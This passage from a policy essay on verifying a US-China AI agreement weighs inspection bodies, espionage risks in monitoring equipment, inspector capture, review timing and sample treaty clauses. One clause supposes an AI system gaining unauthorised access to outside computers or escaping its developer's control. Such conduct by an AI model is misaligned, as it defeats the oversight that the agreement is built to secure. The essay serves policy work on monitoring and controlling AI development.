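Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new body modelled on the OPCW and reject giving the IAEA extra work on AI. The IAEA already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its inspectors look for material with a limited range of uses, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But a new body could take years to start work. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which established the OPCW, in January 1993, and it did not enter into force until April 1997.

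The AI institutes could start sooner, but they are better at testing models than at counting chips. British and American officials have already published a joint assessment of a Chinese model. Beijing might reasonably see those officials as part of a rival government, however competent they are. Their network could be more useful for agreeing on test methods than for judging compliance.

A neutral state could host the trusted computers that re-run declared work, with guards and cameras from both sides, and would not need to supply all the expertise itself. Lippert's results somewhat support involving outside states, though more as signatories than as monitors.

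For the United States and China, the most workable arrangement is probably a joint commission with inspectors from both countries, a small secretariat in a third country, and a panel of private evaluators that both sides approve in advance. The secretariat could choose evaluators from the panel at random and pay them from a common fund. If more states joined, the secretariat could grow into a full inspectorate. This is a judgement about what rivals might accept, since no study has compared the possible arrangements.

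### Objections

Inspectors could learn more than they need to know. A rival who learned a missile's location would still have to attack it, but someone who copied a frontier model could use it immediately. Protected computing may eventually let inspectors test a model without seeing it. Until it is secure enough, the parties could begin with chip counts, power readings and limits on connections, which reveal much less. With these measures, the parties would also learn less about what the chips were doing, so the early agreement could support only modest restrictions.

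The monitoring equipment could itself be used for espionage. Each government would fear that the other had hidden a transmitter or a weakness in a network tap. The two governments could publish the design, build the devices together and let each side take apart a random sample. If a supplier had altered 10% of the devices, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one altered device 88% of the time, but the examiners would still have to recognise the alteration. Baker and colleagues also warn about equipment that can enforce rules, for example by shutting down a rival's chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

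Companies could gain influence over the inspectors who monitor them. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that paid much less than the companies would struggle to keep good staff, and those who stayed might hope for a job at a company they inspected. Paying a hundred specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which large governments could afford. Higher pay would not remove the conflict of interest, so the agency would also need repeat checks by separate teams and waiting periods before inspectors could join a developer. The Gujarat experiment supports using repeat checks as part of a wider reform, but it did not test waiting periods.

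Major powers may refuse to take part. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Chinese officials have long suspected that American proposals are meant to hold China back. A better-designed inspectorate would not resolve these objections. The governments could still start with incident notification and jointly test verification equipment at a few data centres, so that better methods would be ready if a serious accident changed their minds.

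Access to chips could also be part of a bargain. Baker and colleagues argue that governments might not need sweeping export bans if sellers could verify how buyers used the chips. China would then gain access to chips by accepting monitors, and could lose that access after a violation. Moscow similarly gave way over the Krasnoyarsk radar because it wanted further treaties. But the United States tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. If China can soon make good enough chips itself, this offer will lose much of its value.

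### When to hold the first review

AI may also change faster than an agreement can. A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for stopping the development of superintelligence, would hold its first review conference three years after entry into force and further conferences every three years (Article XIV).

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people, doubles every four months. If the best models could complete an eight-hour task when the agreement entered into force, the best models at a review six months later could complete tasks of about 23 hours. If the first review took place after three years, the length would have doubled nine times, to 4,096 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

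The four-month doubling time is uncertain. METR's estimates have ranged from about three months to about seven, depending on the years they cover, and METR considers its measurements of the longest tasks unreliable. The trend could also slow, particularly if developers run short of computing power or if the agreement limits training. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

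| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |

The figure of 512 is not a forecast, but even if task length doubled only once a year, it would increase eightfold before the first conference. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model could become much better at long programming tasks without improving as much at helping someone make a weapon, and a new safeguard could reduce the risk from a more capable model.

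The draft treaty's technical secretariat could change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the executive council, without waiting for a scheduled review conference. This is a good way to keep technical limits current, but it does not replace a joint review, because updating a definition does not require the parties to examine whether anyone is following the rules.

A review after six months would come too early to judge reductions that take years, but it could check declarations, test the incident channel and identify domestic laws that have yet to be passed. Further reviews should follow soon after, because capabilities could change as much in a three-year gap before the next review as in the draft treaty's first interval. Reviews every six months would be demanding, although the OECD's working group on bribery already meets four times a year.

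The parties could also agree to meet early if a major capability appeared or a serious incident occurred. This would protect them if progress were faster than expected. They would need to name in advance who could declare that the condition had been met, since the country with the new capability might want to delay the meeting.

### Sample clauses

The following clauses are starting points for negotiators. The first provides for early joint review:

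> 1. The parties shall meet within six months of entry into force, and every six months after that, to examine together how each party is carrying out this agreement.
> 2. At least 30 days before each meeting, each party shall provide its declarations of chips, evaluations and incidents, with evidence that the other parties can check.
> 3. A party that receives a question about its conduct shall answer in writing within 30 days.
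> 4. At a meeting, the parties may clarify technical definitions and agree on corrective steps. They may change the main limits only through the separate amendment procedure.
> 5. If a party fails to attend a meeting, inspections and data exchanges shall continue.

The second gives a role to a non-party agency:

> The agency shall verify declarations and arrange safety evaluations. It shall choose evaluators at random from a panel that the parties approve before entry into force. A party may reject an evaluator from the panel only for a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality that the agency confirms. The parties shall pay for all evaluations through a common fund. A separate team shall repeat a random 20% of them. Inspectors may visit any declared data centre with 72 hours' notice and speak privately to its staff. No party or developer may punish a person for giving inspectors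 truthful information. The agency shall give all parties its conclusions within 14 days. It may withhold models, code and data, but shall state what kind of evidence it withheld and why. If a party does not correct a confirmed violation within 30 days, the other parties may suspend the benefits listed in the annex.

The third covers incident notification and could stand alone as a first agreement:

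> Each party shall require developers to tell the national authority within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect that an AI system has gained unauthorised access to outside computers or escaped its developer's control. If the incident could seriously affect another party, the national authority shall notify that party within 72 hours of the first good reason for suspicion. A party that learns of an incident from another source may request an explanation, which the other party shall provide within 48 hours. A notification is not an admission of a violation, and no party may use the number of notifications as a measure of compliance. Deliberately concealing an incident is a violation. The parties shall test the notification channel every month.

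The next table separates the choices supported by some evidence from those that depend mainly on judgement. Most of this evidence comes from other fields.

| Choice | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First review at six months | Judgement | No study has isolated the effect of an earlier first review, and the AI trend is uncertain |
| Repeated reviews | Mostly judgement | The detection model favours short intervals, and conduct under the bribery convention improved in a later round |
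| Separate amendment procedure | Weak evidence | Park found more violations of flexible ceasefires, but did not test this separation |
| Inspections continue if a party misses a meeting | Judgement, with one case | Russia stopped New START's commission from meeting, but it also refused inspections |
| Random selection, common fund and repeat checks | Experimental evidence | Similar measures, tested together with higher fees and pay for accuracy, made audits more honest in Gujarat |
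| Private access to staff | Some evidence | Labour practice improved after reports that drew on complaints from unions, though selection could explain part of this |
| Suspension of benefits after a violation | Some evidence | Treaties with enforcement had better results on average, but nobody assigned enforcement at random |
| Choice of agency | Judgement | Past treaties show what states accepted, and no study compares the candidates for AI |
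| No penalty for the number of notifications | Evidence on measurement | Better detection can raise recorded violations while conduct improves |
| Incident thresholds, notice periods and deadlines | Judgement | Governments have not yet tested them for AI |
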